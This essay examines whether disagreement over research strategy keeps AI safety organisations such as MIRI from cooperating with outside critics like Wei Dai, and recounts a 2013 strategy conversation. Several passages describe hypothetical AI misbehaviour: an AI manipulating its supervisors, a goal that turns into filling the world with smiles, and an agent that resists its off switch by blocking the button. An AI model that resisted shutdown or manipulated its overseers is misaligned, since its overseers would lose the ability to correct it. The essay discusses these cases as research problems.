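# Whether disagreement over research approach blocks cooperation between AI safety organisations and outside researchers

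## Kinds of disagreement and kinds of cooperation

AI safety is the study of how to develop advanced artificial intelligence without catastrophic harm. AI safety organisations often hold firm views about which research can help. Many researchers who worry about the same dangers think those views are wrong, but some of them cooperate with the organisations anyway. In July 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced a week-long workshop on the foundations of decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose) and listed Wei Dai among eleven confirmed participants (MIRI, 2013). Dai also published *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a public argument against the institute's strategy of having a small team design a "Friendly AI", an advanced AI built from the start to act well by human values.

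Dai was an outside researcher. He worked on MIRI's problem, but MIRI neither employed nor directed him. Whether a dispute like his prevents cooperation depends on what the two sides disagree about and what the joint work would involve. Cooperation can range from answering a critic to taking a job.

### The organisations and the size of the field

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and took its present name in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because he believed greater intelligence would bring better morals. He gave up that belief, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said it now considers technical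 work very unlikely to succeed in time and wants governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. Critics of MIRI's approach in 2013 and in 2024 may therefore have no objections in common.

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it began funding AI safety in 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion across all causes.

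The frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They employ their own safety researchers and decide which outsiders may examine a model before its release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, mainly by the length of the tasks they complete. It depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. Redwood Research, also a non-profit, is best known for its work on "AI control", which covers methods for using a model safely even if it were trying to work against its operators.

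The field was very small in the early 2010s. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed SIAI in February 2011, and his notes list four salaried full-time employees, a handful of fellows and expenses of about $500,000 a year. In an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), once guessed that "probably about six people" in the world were working on how to control a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the combined spending of FHI and MIRI in 2014 at $1.75 million and says those two did almost all the work. It counts more than 50 organisations with an explicit AI safety programme by 2016.

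By 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked full-time for AI safety organisations, about 600 of them on technical questions. This estimate is based on staff pages and a good deal of guesswork, and it leaves out academics who do similar work under other names. The field has grown since Bostrom's earlier count, but he counted a narrower range of work, so the exact ratio between the two figures means little.

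### What people disagree about

A disagreement about a result concerns what one study, proof or estimate establishes. FHI and SIAI had one in 2012. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts about AI safety strategy, an FHI researcher said colleagues there estimated the danger from a chain of conditional claims (advanced AI is possible this century; if it arrives, it improves itself very fast; if it does that, disaster follows). They gave each claim a probability between 20 and 80 percent and multiplied these to get a risk of between 10 and 20 percent, a figure the researcher gave from memory. The researcher said SIAI regarded AI as the one overwhelming risk. The two institutes could disagree about the probabilities even if both accepted the chain of claims.

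People disagree about method when they expect different kinds of research to produce the answer. MIRI's mathematical programme rested on the assumption that a safe AI needs firm theoretical foundations. Paul Christiano, who was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and was also on the list for the 2013 workshop, commented on Dai's post that he saw no clear need to settle metaethics or decision theory before human-level AI arrives. He saw plausible ways around such problems and thought that most of the remaining questions were empirical, though hard to test. He said he disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points. Views on method also depend on the kind of AI people expect. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant granted that the fastest route to general AI was probably a patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very unlike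 what someone would build if they had started from safety. Anyone who expects the patchwork has reason to ask whether theorems about ideal agents will apply to it.

Strategic disagreements are about who should build what, and when. In 2012, the FHI researcher thought a Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and wanted to push developers toward an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Another commenter objected that an oracle is much closer to a dangerous AI than to a friendly one. The researcher had not tried to resolve the disagreement with SIAI, explaining that even if SIAI was right, the group gained from having somebody look into the alternatives. On that view, a strategic disagreement can be a reason to divide up the work.

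Disagreements about values concern which outcome would be good, and the same comments contain an extreme example. One commenter accepted SIAI's claim that Friendly AI is extremely hard to get right, but concluded that, because a botched attempt could create endless suffering, people should seriously consider building a machine that would leave the universe lifeless. The commenter and SIAI could have agreed on every fact about AI and still had no project to work on together. Dai and Yudkowsky, by contrast, both wanted AI to serve human values, but Dai feared that MIRI would reach wrong answers and believe them right.

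Method and strategy together make up an organisation's general approach, which is its view of which research methods and which overall plan can make advanced AI safe. A single result can change without changing the approach, and people with the same values can hold very different approaches. Actual disputes tend to mix several kinds of disagreement. Karnofsky told SIAI in 2011 that he accepted many of its most controversial views, including the claim that a badly designed AI could threaten humanity's existence. He doubted that SIAI's particular research would help, which is a disagreement about approach. He also doubted that it had the right team, which is a judgement of competence that someone who fully shared SIAI's approach could also have made.

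### How much agreement each kind of cooperation needs

The table runs from the forms of cooperation that need least agreement to those that need most. The order is rough.

| Form of cooperation | What the two sides must agree on |
|---|---|
| Replying to criticism | The point deserves an answer |
| Reviewing a draft | The text should be accurate, whatever it concludes |
| Attending a workshop | One topic is worth some days of joint work |
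| Sharing data or model access | The recipient will handle the material safely and report on it fairly |
| Funding | The work is a better use of the money than the alternatives |
| Co-authoring | The method and conclusions of one paper |
| Signing a joint statement | The wording of a public text, and the use of saying it together |
| Taking a job | The employer may direct the work in line with its own plan |

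An organisation can review a draft written by one of its critics. Two SIAI staff members read Karnofsky's notes of the 2011 interview, and he kept his doubts in the notes while adding their corrections to the text or printing them as comments beside it.

A workshop requires little more than a shared topic. MIRI's September 2013 workshop had 11 participants, according to its *2013 in Review*, and only Yudkowsky, of the 11 people on the advance list, belonged to MIRI. The others came from universities, Google and a start-up, or worked independently. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Dai again for November 2017, together with Christiano, who had by then moved to OpenAI. In July 2018, MIRI's research interns spent a weekend with interns from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has its own research programme.

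Sharing material is harder, because it cannot be taken back. SIAI told Karnofsky that publishing knowledge generally useful for building advanced AI might be dangerous and could work directly against its mission. An organisation with that worry has to trust the recipient to be cautious as well as honest, and how cautious a person is depends a good deal on their strategy.

Joint statements are hard to place in this order because who will sign depends so much on the wording. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI counted the statement among that year's encouraging signs, although it wants governments to stop what these companies are trying to build. The statement mentions no research method or policy, and one that called for a moratorium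 would have had different signatories.

Employment seems to require the most agreement, but MIRI's staff disagree about its approach. Lisa Thiergart argued in a dissent attached to the 2024 strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The same document reports that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt technical alignment (making an AI's aims match human ones) until it has found ways to enhance human intelligence. MIRI still funds such research. An employee apparently needs to accept the employer's right to choose a plan, but not to believe in it.

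### When disagreement is the cause

Two parties who disagree may have other reasons for not working together. Disagreement blocks cooperation only if they would have worked together without it. This test matters more now that the field has grown. Six people form 15 possible pairs, and 1,100 people form about 600,000. Almost none of those pairs will ever write a paper or run an experiment together, whatever they think of each other's methods.

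When researchers do not work with an organisation, the simplest explanation other than disagreement is a mismatch of skills. MIRI asked applicants to its 2013 workshop for a strong background in mathematics, which ruled out many people who did not disagree with its strategy. It also describes itself as a fan of Redwood Research, and often suggests that researchers and engineers apply there when they do not fit its own unusual research niches. Anyone counting who works where would treat these people as lost to MIRI, even though disagreement was not the reason.

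Researchers also publish in different venues and so may never come across one another's work. In 2011 SIAI's publications were in philosophy, which Karnofsky thought was of questionable relevance to the problem, and SIAI was trying to get into academic journals partly to reach other scholars. Employers also impose limits that have nothing to do with opinions. A company may forbid its staff to discuss unreleased models, and a charity's legal status restricts its political work. Such a restriction can also lead to cooperation. MIRI says that its legal status limits its policy programme and that it works closely with organisations of other legal forms, which are freer to engage in advocacy.

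When someone doesn't reply for lack of time, it looks the same as a refusal. In the exchange under his post, Dai answered only part of a long comment from Christiano because he was busy that day, and put off the rest until later or until the two met. If the thread had ended there, a reader might have concluded from the missing answer that the two could not talk.

Secrecy is hard to classify because it sometimes results from the disagreement. A company that guards a trade secret would also keep it from people who share its views on safety. But SIAI was reluctant to publish because of its strategy, since it wanted a Friendly AI to exist before any other kind and feared helping the competition. Karnofsky thought that policy was probably mistaken. When an outsider can't get hold of work because of a strategy like SIAI's, the difference in approach is still the cause, though indirectly.

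By this test, Karnofsky's doubts about SIAI probably did not block money from new donors that year. He came away from the interview "a pretty long way from sold" on its team and approach, and GiveWell did not recommend it to new donors. But SIAI had told him during the conversation that it had no immediate plans for more funding, and he concluded that it was not yet asking for a recommendation. His doubts could have mattered for SIAI's existing donors, because he was also considering whether to tell them to stop giving.

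For Dai, the test clearly shows that disagreement did not block workshop participation, since he was on the lists in both 2013 and 2017 despite his objections. It does not show whether disagreement blocked closer cooperation. Both lists describe him as independent, but they don't establish whether he would have joined MIRI had he shared its strategy or never wanted a job there.

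## Whether to help an organisation whose strategy one thinks harmful

MIRI was willing to have Wei Dai at its 2013 workshop, so the decision to attend was his. An outside researcher in that position may conclude that helping would be wrong, in which case disagreement blocks cooperation even though the organisation is willing to cooperate. The strength of the researcher's reason for staying away depends on whether they think the organisation's work is useless or harmful.

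### Useless work and harmful work

Suppose a mathematician believes that an organisation's research will never make AI safer. That may be reason enough to decline a week at its workshop, since she could spend the week on something better. But if the organisation only wants a proof she has already written, sending it takes almost no time, and her belief that the research won't help is no reason to refuse.

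If the researcher believes that the organisation's work makes a catastrophe more likely, she should hesitate to send even the proof. She would still lose nothing by sending it, but it could help the organisation do more damage. Unless she thinks the work is harmful, she can't justify withholding help that she loses nothing by giving.

Stuart Armstrong, the FHI researcher who favoured Oracle AI in the 2012 comments on AI safety strategy, had the milder kind of objection. He expected any Friendly AI design that Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed on to work, but he thought they were unlikely to agree on one. He thought they were more likely to agree on how to build an oracle, though an oracle was less likely to be safe. He chose to explore several other routes himself. His view did not imply that SIAI's own research was dangerous, and by 2013 the institute had paid him to write an introductory e-book.

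Dai distinguished useless work from harmful work in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. He told Yudkowsky that if he feared only that MIRI would fail to solve its philosophical problems and "waste your donors' money", he would certainly want it to try. He made an exception for research that could bring dangerous AI closer even if it failed. His main fear was that MIRI would solve the problems wrongly and not notice.

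The line between useless and harmful work is less clear in practice, since useless work can use up money and people that better projects need. A critic who gives a hopeless programme a free proof may make it look productive and help it win its next grant. That critic thinks the programme at least mildly harmful, and has to ask how much difference one proof would make.

### Dai's case against MIRI's strategy

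Dai's 2013 post began with a claim by Carl Shulman, a strategy researcher paid by MIRI. Shulman expected a small, careful team to demand very high standards of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai replied with the "outside view", which means judging a project by the record of similar projects. Philosophers have almost never solved an important problem well enough to agree on the answer. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to make many philosophical assumptions, some of which might shape the world permanently. Dai asked how any team could meet a high standard of proof for such a design, and why a team should aim for a standard it could foresee missing.

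Dai also thought MIRI was already doing damage. Its mathematicians worked on decision theory and on "reflection", roughly how a system can reason about itself and its own changes. He believed this work could bring dangerous AI sooner, leaving less time for the things he hoped would come first, such as enhancing human intelligence. One commenter doubted that work on reflection would have this effect, because he thought it had much more to do with keeping an AI's goals stable than with making it intelligent.

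Dai had acted on this worry before. In 2011 he said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He argued that decision theory was only one of many problems that builders of a Friendly AI would have to solve, so even a complete solution would leave their chance of success tiny. A small increase in the risk that unfriendly AI came first would therefore outweigh the gain. Another participant answered that nobody could separate decision theory from the theory of Friendly AI, and that a few people keeping quiet would hardly slow anyone down. Dai replied that those few people made up a large share of everyone trying to get decision theory right for AI. When the same participant suggested doing the work without publishing it, Dai thought this would lose much of the benefit, and that secrets are very hard to keep.

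By 2013 Dai was also worried about the people MIRI attracted. In a separate exchange, he told Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, that talented people who came for the safety problems might get interested in making AI more capable, and that their papers would draw in others who cared only about the technical puzzles. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous. Muehlhauser asked whether Dai wouldn't rather have an AI that had received 120 points of safety effort than one that had received 40. Dai wasn't sure. He thought an almost-friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, because goals that produce suffering may differ only slightly from good goals.

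Muehlhauser accepted that point. He said the question was how much more likely an attempt at Friendly AI would make such an outcome, and he expected work on Friendly AI to answer it better than any other research he could think of. Dai thought this was a risky way to find out. They disagreed about whether people had to do the research to learn how dangerous it was, and they could not settle that by argument.

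Christiano, who disagreed with both Dai and Yudkowsky, tried to quantify the dispute about speed. He would tentatively welcome a project that brought serious AI safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI itself forward, and at ten times as much he would call it a clear win. He took Dai to be saying that it would be a loss at any ratio. Dai answered that safety work is hard to do ahead of time because it depends on how the AI is built, so after each advance careful developers would have to stop and work out new safety methods while their competitors went ahead. Someone who accepts Dai's argument may therefore consider a project harmful even though Christiano would fund it.

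### Why Dai went, and what MIRI answered

A commenter who saw Dai's name on MIRI's website asked whether he was worried about "throwing fuel on the fire". Dai replied that he was human and had conflicting motives, and that he was going to the workshop because he was really curious where the participants would take decision theory. Somebody else suggested that attending would be a good way to check MIRI's competence. Dai said this wasn't his main reason, since he already had a rough idea of it from MIRI's writings and an SIAI workshop he had attended a few years earlier.

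Dai also hoped that MIRI's people might take his concerns more seriously face to face, because he complained that they often failed to answer his criticisms of their strategy. At that point Christiano was the only person he counted as affiliated with MIRI who had replied to the post, which Dai had written mainly for Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser, speaking for himself, replied that explaining strategy and answering critics takes an enormous amount of time. He estimated that Bostrom would need about two and a half years, and hundreds of hours of help from other people, to set out perhaps a tenth of the basics in *Superintelligence*, the book on the dangers of advanced AI that he was then writing. Dai called this a generic excuse, though a fair one to give people who knew little about the subject. His own posts shared most of MIRI's assumptions and each dealt with only one or two points of disagreement,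 so he couldn't see whose criticisms would be worth answering if his weren't.

Muehlhauser responded to the complaint by asking which discussions Dai most wanted MIRI to take up, replying to the two posts Dai named, and offering to continue others that MIRI had dropped. Yudkowsky, who had by then joined the thread, argued that hard philosophical problems aren't hard in the way that predicting a protein's structure is, and that the true answers should fit on a page once people have cleared up their confusion. Dai objected that even a one-word answer can be hard to find, as with the open problem in computer science of whether P equals NP.

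Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with philosophers. He said he learned little from their failure to agree about free will, because they thought in ways he would never consider trying. He thought Gary Drescher had solved free will the same way he had, and he would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at one of the problems Yudkowsky planned to attack. Dai asked whether anyone besides Drescher belonged in that group, and reminded Yudkowsky that he used to claim to have solved metaethics, with a solution Dai found thoroughly unsatisfying.

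Neither man conceded, but Dai said he was now satisfied with MIRI's level of engagement, provided that Yudkowsky didn't suddenly disappear from the discussion as he sometimes had before. Dai had wanted a serious answer from MIRI, and he could get one without changing anyone's strategy. MIRI kept agent foundations as its main focus for several more years.

### A sum for the outsider

Dai never published a calculation, and curiosity may have decided the matter for him. Someone who does want to calculate can add up four things:

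value of helping = value of speeding up the organisation's programme + value of the result to others + (chance of influencing the organisation × gain if that happens) − the outsider's own cost

An outsider who thinks an organisation's strategy is harmful will count speeding it up as a harm. They should count only the harm their own help adds, which is usually far smaller than all the harm the organisation might do. If someone equally able would otherwise take their place at the workshop, that added harm is close to zero.

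In an example with invented numbers, the outsider in both cases sees a one-in-ten chance of causing a change of course worth 10, so the expected value of influence is 1.

| | Speeding the programme | Result's value to others | Influence | Outsider's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many other researchers can use the result | −3 | +4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| The result is of little use elsewhere | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

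The upper row adds up to +1 (−3 + 4 + 1 − 1), so the outsider should help, while the lower row adds up to −2 (−3 + 1 + 1 − 1), so the outsider should not. The outsider thinks equally badly of the organisation's strategy in both rows. With the other numbers fixed, helping is worthwhile once the result is worth more than 3 to other people. If the result is worth only 1 to them, the outsider would need a better than 30 percent chance of changing the organisation's course to justify helping, which is a lot to expect from a week's visit.

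The same numbers also support the distinction between useless and harmful work. If the result is of little use elsewhere and helping requires nothing of the outsider, an outsider who thinks the programme harmful gets −3 + 1 + 1 − 0 = −1 and should still refuse. One who thinks it merely useless replaces the −3 with 0 and gets +2.

The result can do others more harm than good. In 2011, Dai worried that anyone building AI without regard for safety could use a good decision theory too. A result that many people can use is more valuable to outside safety researchers but also more dangerous in careless hands, so wide usefulness isn't always a reason to help. If an organisation keeps its results private, as MIRI later did by default for several years, other researchers gain almost nothing from them.

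Influence is probably the easiest item to overestimate. An outsider who already wants to go, as Dai did, can always imagine a conversation that changes the director's mind. Dai had doubts about this. When Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk during Dai's visit, Dai warned that Yudkowsky was much better than him at arguing in real time.

### What Dai feared and what happened

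Dai returned to the dispute twelve years later. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) he gave five reasons why MIRI's plan had been bad even on what people knew in 2013:

- MIRI relied on novel and controversial philosophy of its own.
- A small team could not be sure of finding every hidden safety problem.
- Success would have given a small group power over the whole world.
- Most of the world would not have agreed to this if anyone had told them.
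- The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who called for a pause to get attention.

The harm he now describes came through talks and introductions, and the list omits his old claim that MIRI's theorems would speed up AI. Shane Legg first heard about AI of human-level generality in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

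Steven Byrnes replied in the comments with what he called about 75 percent his honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocacy. He thought Dai had treated two separate decisions as one. MIRI had decided to try to build a Friendly AI, and it had also decided to tell the world loudly that advanced AI was coming and dangerous. The warnings may well have brought AI closer, though they also helped create the field of AI alignment. He doubted that the decision to try to build a Friendly AI had mattered much. DeepMind's founders pursued a very different line of research, and he guessed that they expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful.

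Byrnes's distinction matters for the outsider's choice, because a visitor to a decision theory workshop helps with the mathematics and adds little to the publicity. If Byrnes is right, Dai's attendance probably did less harm than Dai's own 2013 view implied, though Dai may still have been right to worry. In a later comment under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai said it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for building a safe AI had been far from correct, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world. Another commenter saw MIRI's record more favourably, because MIRI stopped and changed course when its confidential research failed, as Shulman had predicted a careful team would.

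### Working at or with AI companies

Dai thinks that many of his arguments apply to the companies now trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Critics deciding whether to work for one of these companies face a bigger choice than he did in 2013, because a job lasts for years and the employer is already building the technology they fear.

Joe Carlsmith made the case for joining when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that specifies it. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* sets out his view of safety-minded people who work at frontier companies. He was uncertain, but thought a job inside one might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety. He also said that the existential risk was substantial, and he supported holding back AI capabilities. He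 could therefore take the job without believing that the race was safe, as long as he believed that his own part in it would do more good than harm.

Dai's 2025 post provides the easiest basis for a case for staying out, although he wrote about projects, not about taking jobs. He argued that even if making an AI safe turned out to be technically easy, a small group would still be gambling with other people's lives without their consent. He linked this to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to refuse that isn't included in the sum of good and bad effects, which is that the people put at risk didn't give permission.

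Byrnes replied that somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later, and that any project that does will have nearly all the faults on Dai's list. Byrnes therefore thought Dai had to offer something better, not just show that one project has these faults. Dai's alternative was to raise human intelligence first, for example by selecting embryos, and to delay AI in the meantime. Byrnes objected that a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on dangerous AI as well as on safety.

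Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general knowledge). He said neither company was acting responsibly. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that someone less careful would get there first if they didn't. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" and said a company shouldn't settle such a question in its internal chats. He said anyone who wanted to take that gamble should have to be far more certain that no safer path existed.

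Coxon and Byrnes disagree about how much the race can be slowed. If nothing can slow it, one company's withdrawal changes little, and its staff do little harm by staying. Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down together, and he thought a global race might call for a temporary ban on improving models. In his view, staff who treat the race as inevitable help make it inevitable.

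The two sides also disagree about influence from within. Carlsmith can help write the document that shapes Claude, whereas an outsider can only criticise it. But his pay gives him an interest in Anthropic's success. Under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in the company, since someone with his job might have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe, and ought not to lose a huge sum by saying so. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. Being able to quit makes it easier to object, but the precaution relies on his own judgement of when his incentives have started to affect him.

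Coxon's account gives another reason to doubt influence from within. He said that executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If that is true, many insiders have influence that they aren't using in public. His departure drew attention that he would have struggled to get as an employee. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, said his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Someone who favours staying could answer that attention is not a change in company policy, and that Coxon no longer has a say in how Anthropic trains its next model.

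Two employees still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that this set his resignation apart from earlier ones. Their agreement suggests that staff can criticise the company in public without leaving first, which supports the case for working inside. Coxon himself urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to push for different conditions, which they can do only while some of them still work there.

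Whether helping does more good than harm depends on the job, even within the same company. A pretraining researcher who thinks the AI race is harmful speeds it up directly, and their work does little for anyone outside if the company keeps its methods secret. They need a good chance of real influence to justify staying. Someone who works on a model's character may reduce the danger, but may also strengthen the company in the race by making its product more attractive.

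Outside researchers who test a company's models before release face the same choice with less at stake, since they can stop after any project. Their work also helps the company, which can fix the faults they find and cite their tests as a sign of care. Much depends on whether they may publish, because governments and rival developers can act on a dangerous result that testers make public, while testers who report only to the company must rely on influencing it.

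## What debates and joint tests between opponents achieve

Wei Dai said he was satisfied with MIRI's answers in 2013, although neither side had changed its mind. If poor communication keeps an organisation and its critics from working together, better debate should go further and make cooperation possible. A less hopeful view is that debate only shows opponents what keeps them apart. Several groups have published debates or run joint studies with their opponents, so there is some evidence on both views.

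### The October 2013 conversation

Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often complained to each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. Steinhardt was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, and Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a biophysicist there. Karnofsky admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why, and in October 2013 he arranged for the three of them to meet Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of that meeting.

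Yudkowsky began by describing MIRI's plan. The world did not seem to be making AI friendly on its own, so MIRI would find people who could work through the theoretical problems, and the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of approaching an unknown AI project thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe. He thought whoever built the AI would need to have worried about safety from the start.

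Karnofsky had three questions:

- Should MIRI think mainly about building its own Friendly AI, or about producing research that anyone can use?
- Are its technical problems likely to be worth solving, for its own team or for others?
- Is it trying to attract the community of researchers that matters most?

Steinhardt listed three disagreements. He did not think AI researchers generally accepted reflection as an important problem. He doubted that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best skills for the work. He also questioned whether safety had to be built in from the start. He argued that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add safety, and that building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach.

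Amodei asked how far the need for safety extends into an AI's components. Vision systems classify images in ways that nobody fully understands, and he doubted that this made them dangerous. He imagined Google building a vision system that could see about as well as a person and selling it for flying planes or steering robots. He asked whether someone could use that system in a Friendly AI, or whether the way Google built it would already have made it unsafe.

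Yudkowsky was basically happy to include a learning module, provided that its makers understood the learning algorithm and that the module only formed beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about modules that choose actions, especially those that choose how the system rewrites itself, because a mistake there can permanently change the system's purpose. He considered nearly all the machine learning of the time acceptable at its existing level of power. He thought a project that started from a Friendly AI design could use ordinary parts in many places, but he worried that people would first build a powerful AI from such parts and then try to add friendliness, which probably wouldn't work.

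This was a much narrower claim than the one Amodei had set out to question, and the argument moved on to testing. Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees for exactly the cases they cover. After a thousand good draws from a barrel, if each draw is independent and comes from the same mix, he would put the chance of the next one being bad at less than one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives 1 in 1,002.) Ten thousand successes in simulation don't justify the same confidence about the first use in the real world, because that use is a draw from a different barrel. He expected the difference to be greatest for a superintelligence, which would meet conditions that no earlier test had included and could change its own code.

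His example was an AI that seems to make people happy. While it is weak, it can only get people to smile by making them happy, and it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

Steinhardt and Amodei thought it strange that a machine with a detailed model of human beings would have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that an AI that couldn't cope with constantly changing circumstances would break down long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the machine did understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood the machine. He argued that a system with false beliefs can notice its bad predictions, but gets no such signal when its goals are wrong. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might still go together, since many dangerous designs would fail early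 for other reasons. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that it could work and still be unsafe.

Neither side changed its position on testing, but they were closer than a simple split between proof and statistics. Yudkowsky wanted something like proof only at the core of the system, where it modifies itself, and probabilistic reasoning elsewhere, including about the outside world. Muehlhauser compared the job to sending a robot to Mars, which combines testing, proof and spare hardware. Yudkowsky still doubted that testing alone could justify even 90 percent confidence in a superintelligence.

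Karnofsky then objected that everyone was assuming an AI that receives a goal and maximises it on its own. He expected many chances to test and learn before anyone faced that situation. He thought the philosophical problems were real, but that people would solve them more easily with better AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky thought that people who relied on human supervision had no concrete plan for stopping the AI from manipulating its supervisors.

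Transparency, meaning how well people can read an AI's internal workings, was the closest the group came to a crux, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the "linchpin". Karnofsky split it into the questions of how hard transparency is and how much developers will want it anyway. On the second question, Yudkowsky thought that developers first find an algorithm that performs well and only then try to interpret it, giving up if that proves hard. Steinhardt thought they do both together, because programmers need some understanding of a system to debug it.

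But transparency was only part of the dispute. When Amodei asked how many times more emphasis on it the field would need, Yudkowsky answered that more effort would help only if AI turned out to be easy to make transparent. He also suspected that they disagreed about other things, possibly including how much of what people value would survive a small error in an AI's goals.

After lunch they argued about competence. Yudkowsky said that people who invent Friendly AI designs don't try to break them, whereas computer security experts would. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it was circular to treat this as evidence that he had rare skills, since all his examples came from a field that hardly anyone took seriously yet, and they asked for an example from another field. Yudkowsky said he had no theory of why others failed and did not want to explain the matter by special qualities of his own. Steinhardt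 thought Yudkowsky judged people by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious. Better arguments about AI would not have settled the disagreement, because each side was judging whose arguments to trust.

### What the conversation settled

The participants corrected several mistaken beliefs about each other's views. Amodei had not known that Yudkowsky thought an AI that has no goals and only answers questions might be feasible. Yudkowsky's objection was that it would take about fifty years longer to build than a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky, in turn, had overestimated how easy Karnofsky thought Friendly AI would be. Karnofsky thought it was so hard that MIRI's small team had basically no chance, and that it would take better AI tools and a large academic field comparable to string theory.

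The clearest misunderstanding concerned the "Löbian obstacle", one of MIRI's best-known research problems. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons in such a system therefore has trouble approving a successor that reasons the same way. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that this was not a big obstacle to AI, and had always thought he meant it was a small one. Yudkowsky meant that it might never arise, and he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to start work on. Steinhardt, who had only skimmed the MIRI paper that gave an example of how the obstacle might disappear, found that he agreed with this view more than he had thought.

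They also turned out to agree that MIRI should engage with academics, which Muehlhauser said he was already doing every working day. The remaining questions were which academics to approach and how much of the work to do in public. Yudkowsky estimated that 90 percent of the work on Friendly AI would be building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing the research could also help careless builders.

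Late in the discussion, Karnofsky said he still had no straight answer on whether safety had to be built in from the ground up, and that nobody had discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was good. The last exchange came closest to addressing the agenda. Steinhardt said he was much more excited about a different problem, how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal that nobody had written down for it. Yudkowsky proposed the problem of designing an agent that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself but has no incentive to remove its own off switch.

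Steinhardt first suggested a program that regularly reads an input and stops if the input is a one. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the computer and not the mind running on it, which would build itself another computer as soon as it could. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that gets as much of what it wants as it can while always keeping a working switch. Yudkowsky asked whether such an agent would put its hand between a person and the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would. Steinhardt now understood the problem but concluded that it was too early to work on it, because the hard version depended on several other problems. By the end of the transcript, they agreed on how to break a large problem into smaller ones, but not on which smaller one to work on.

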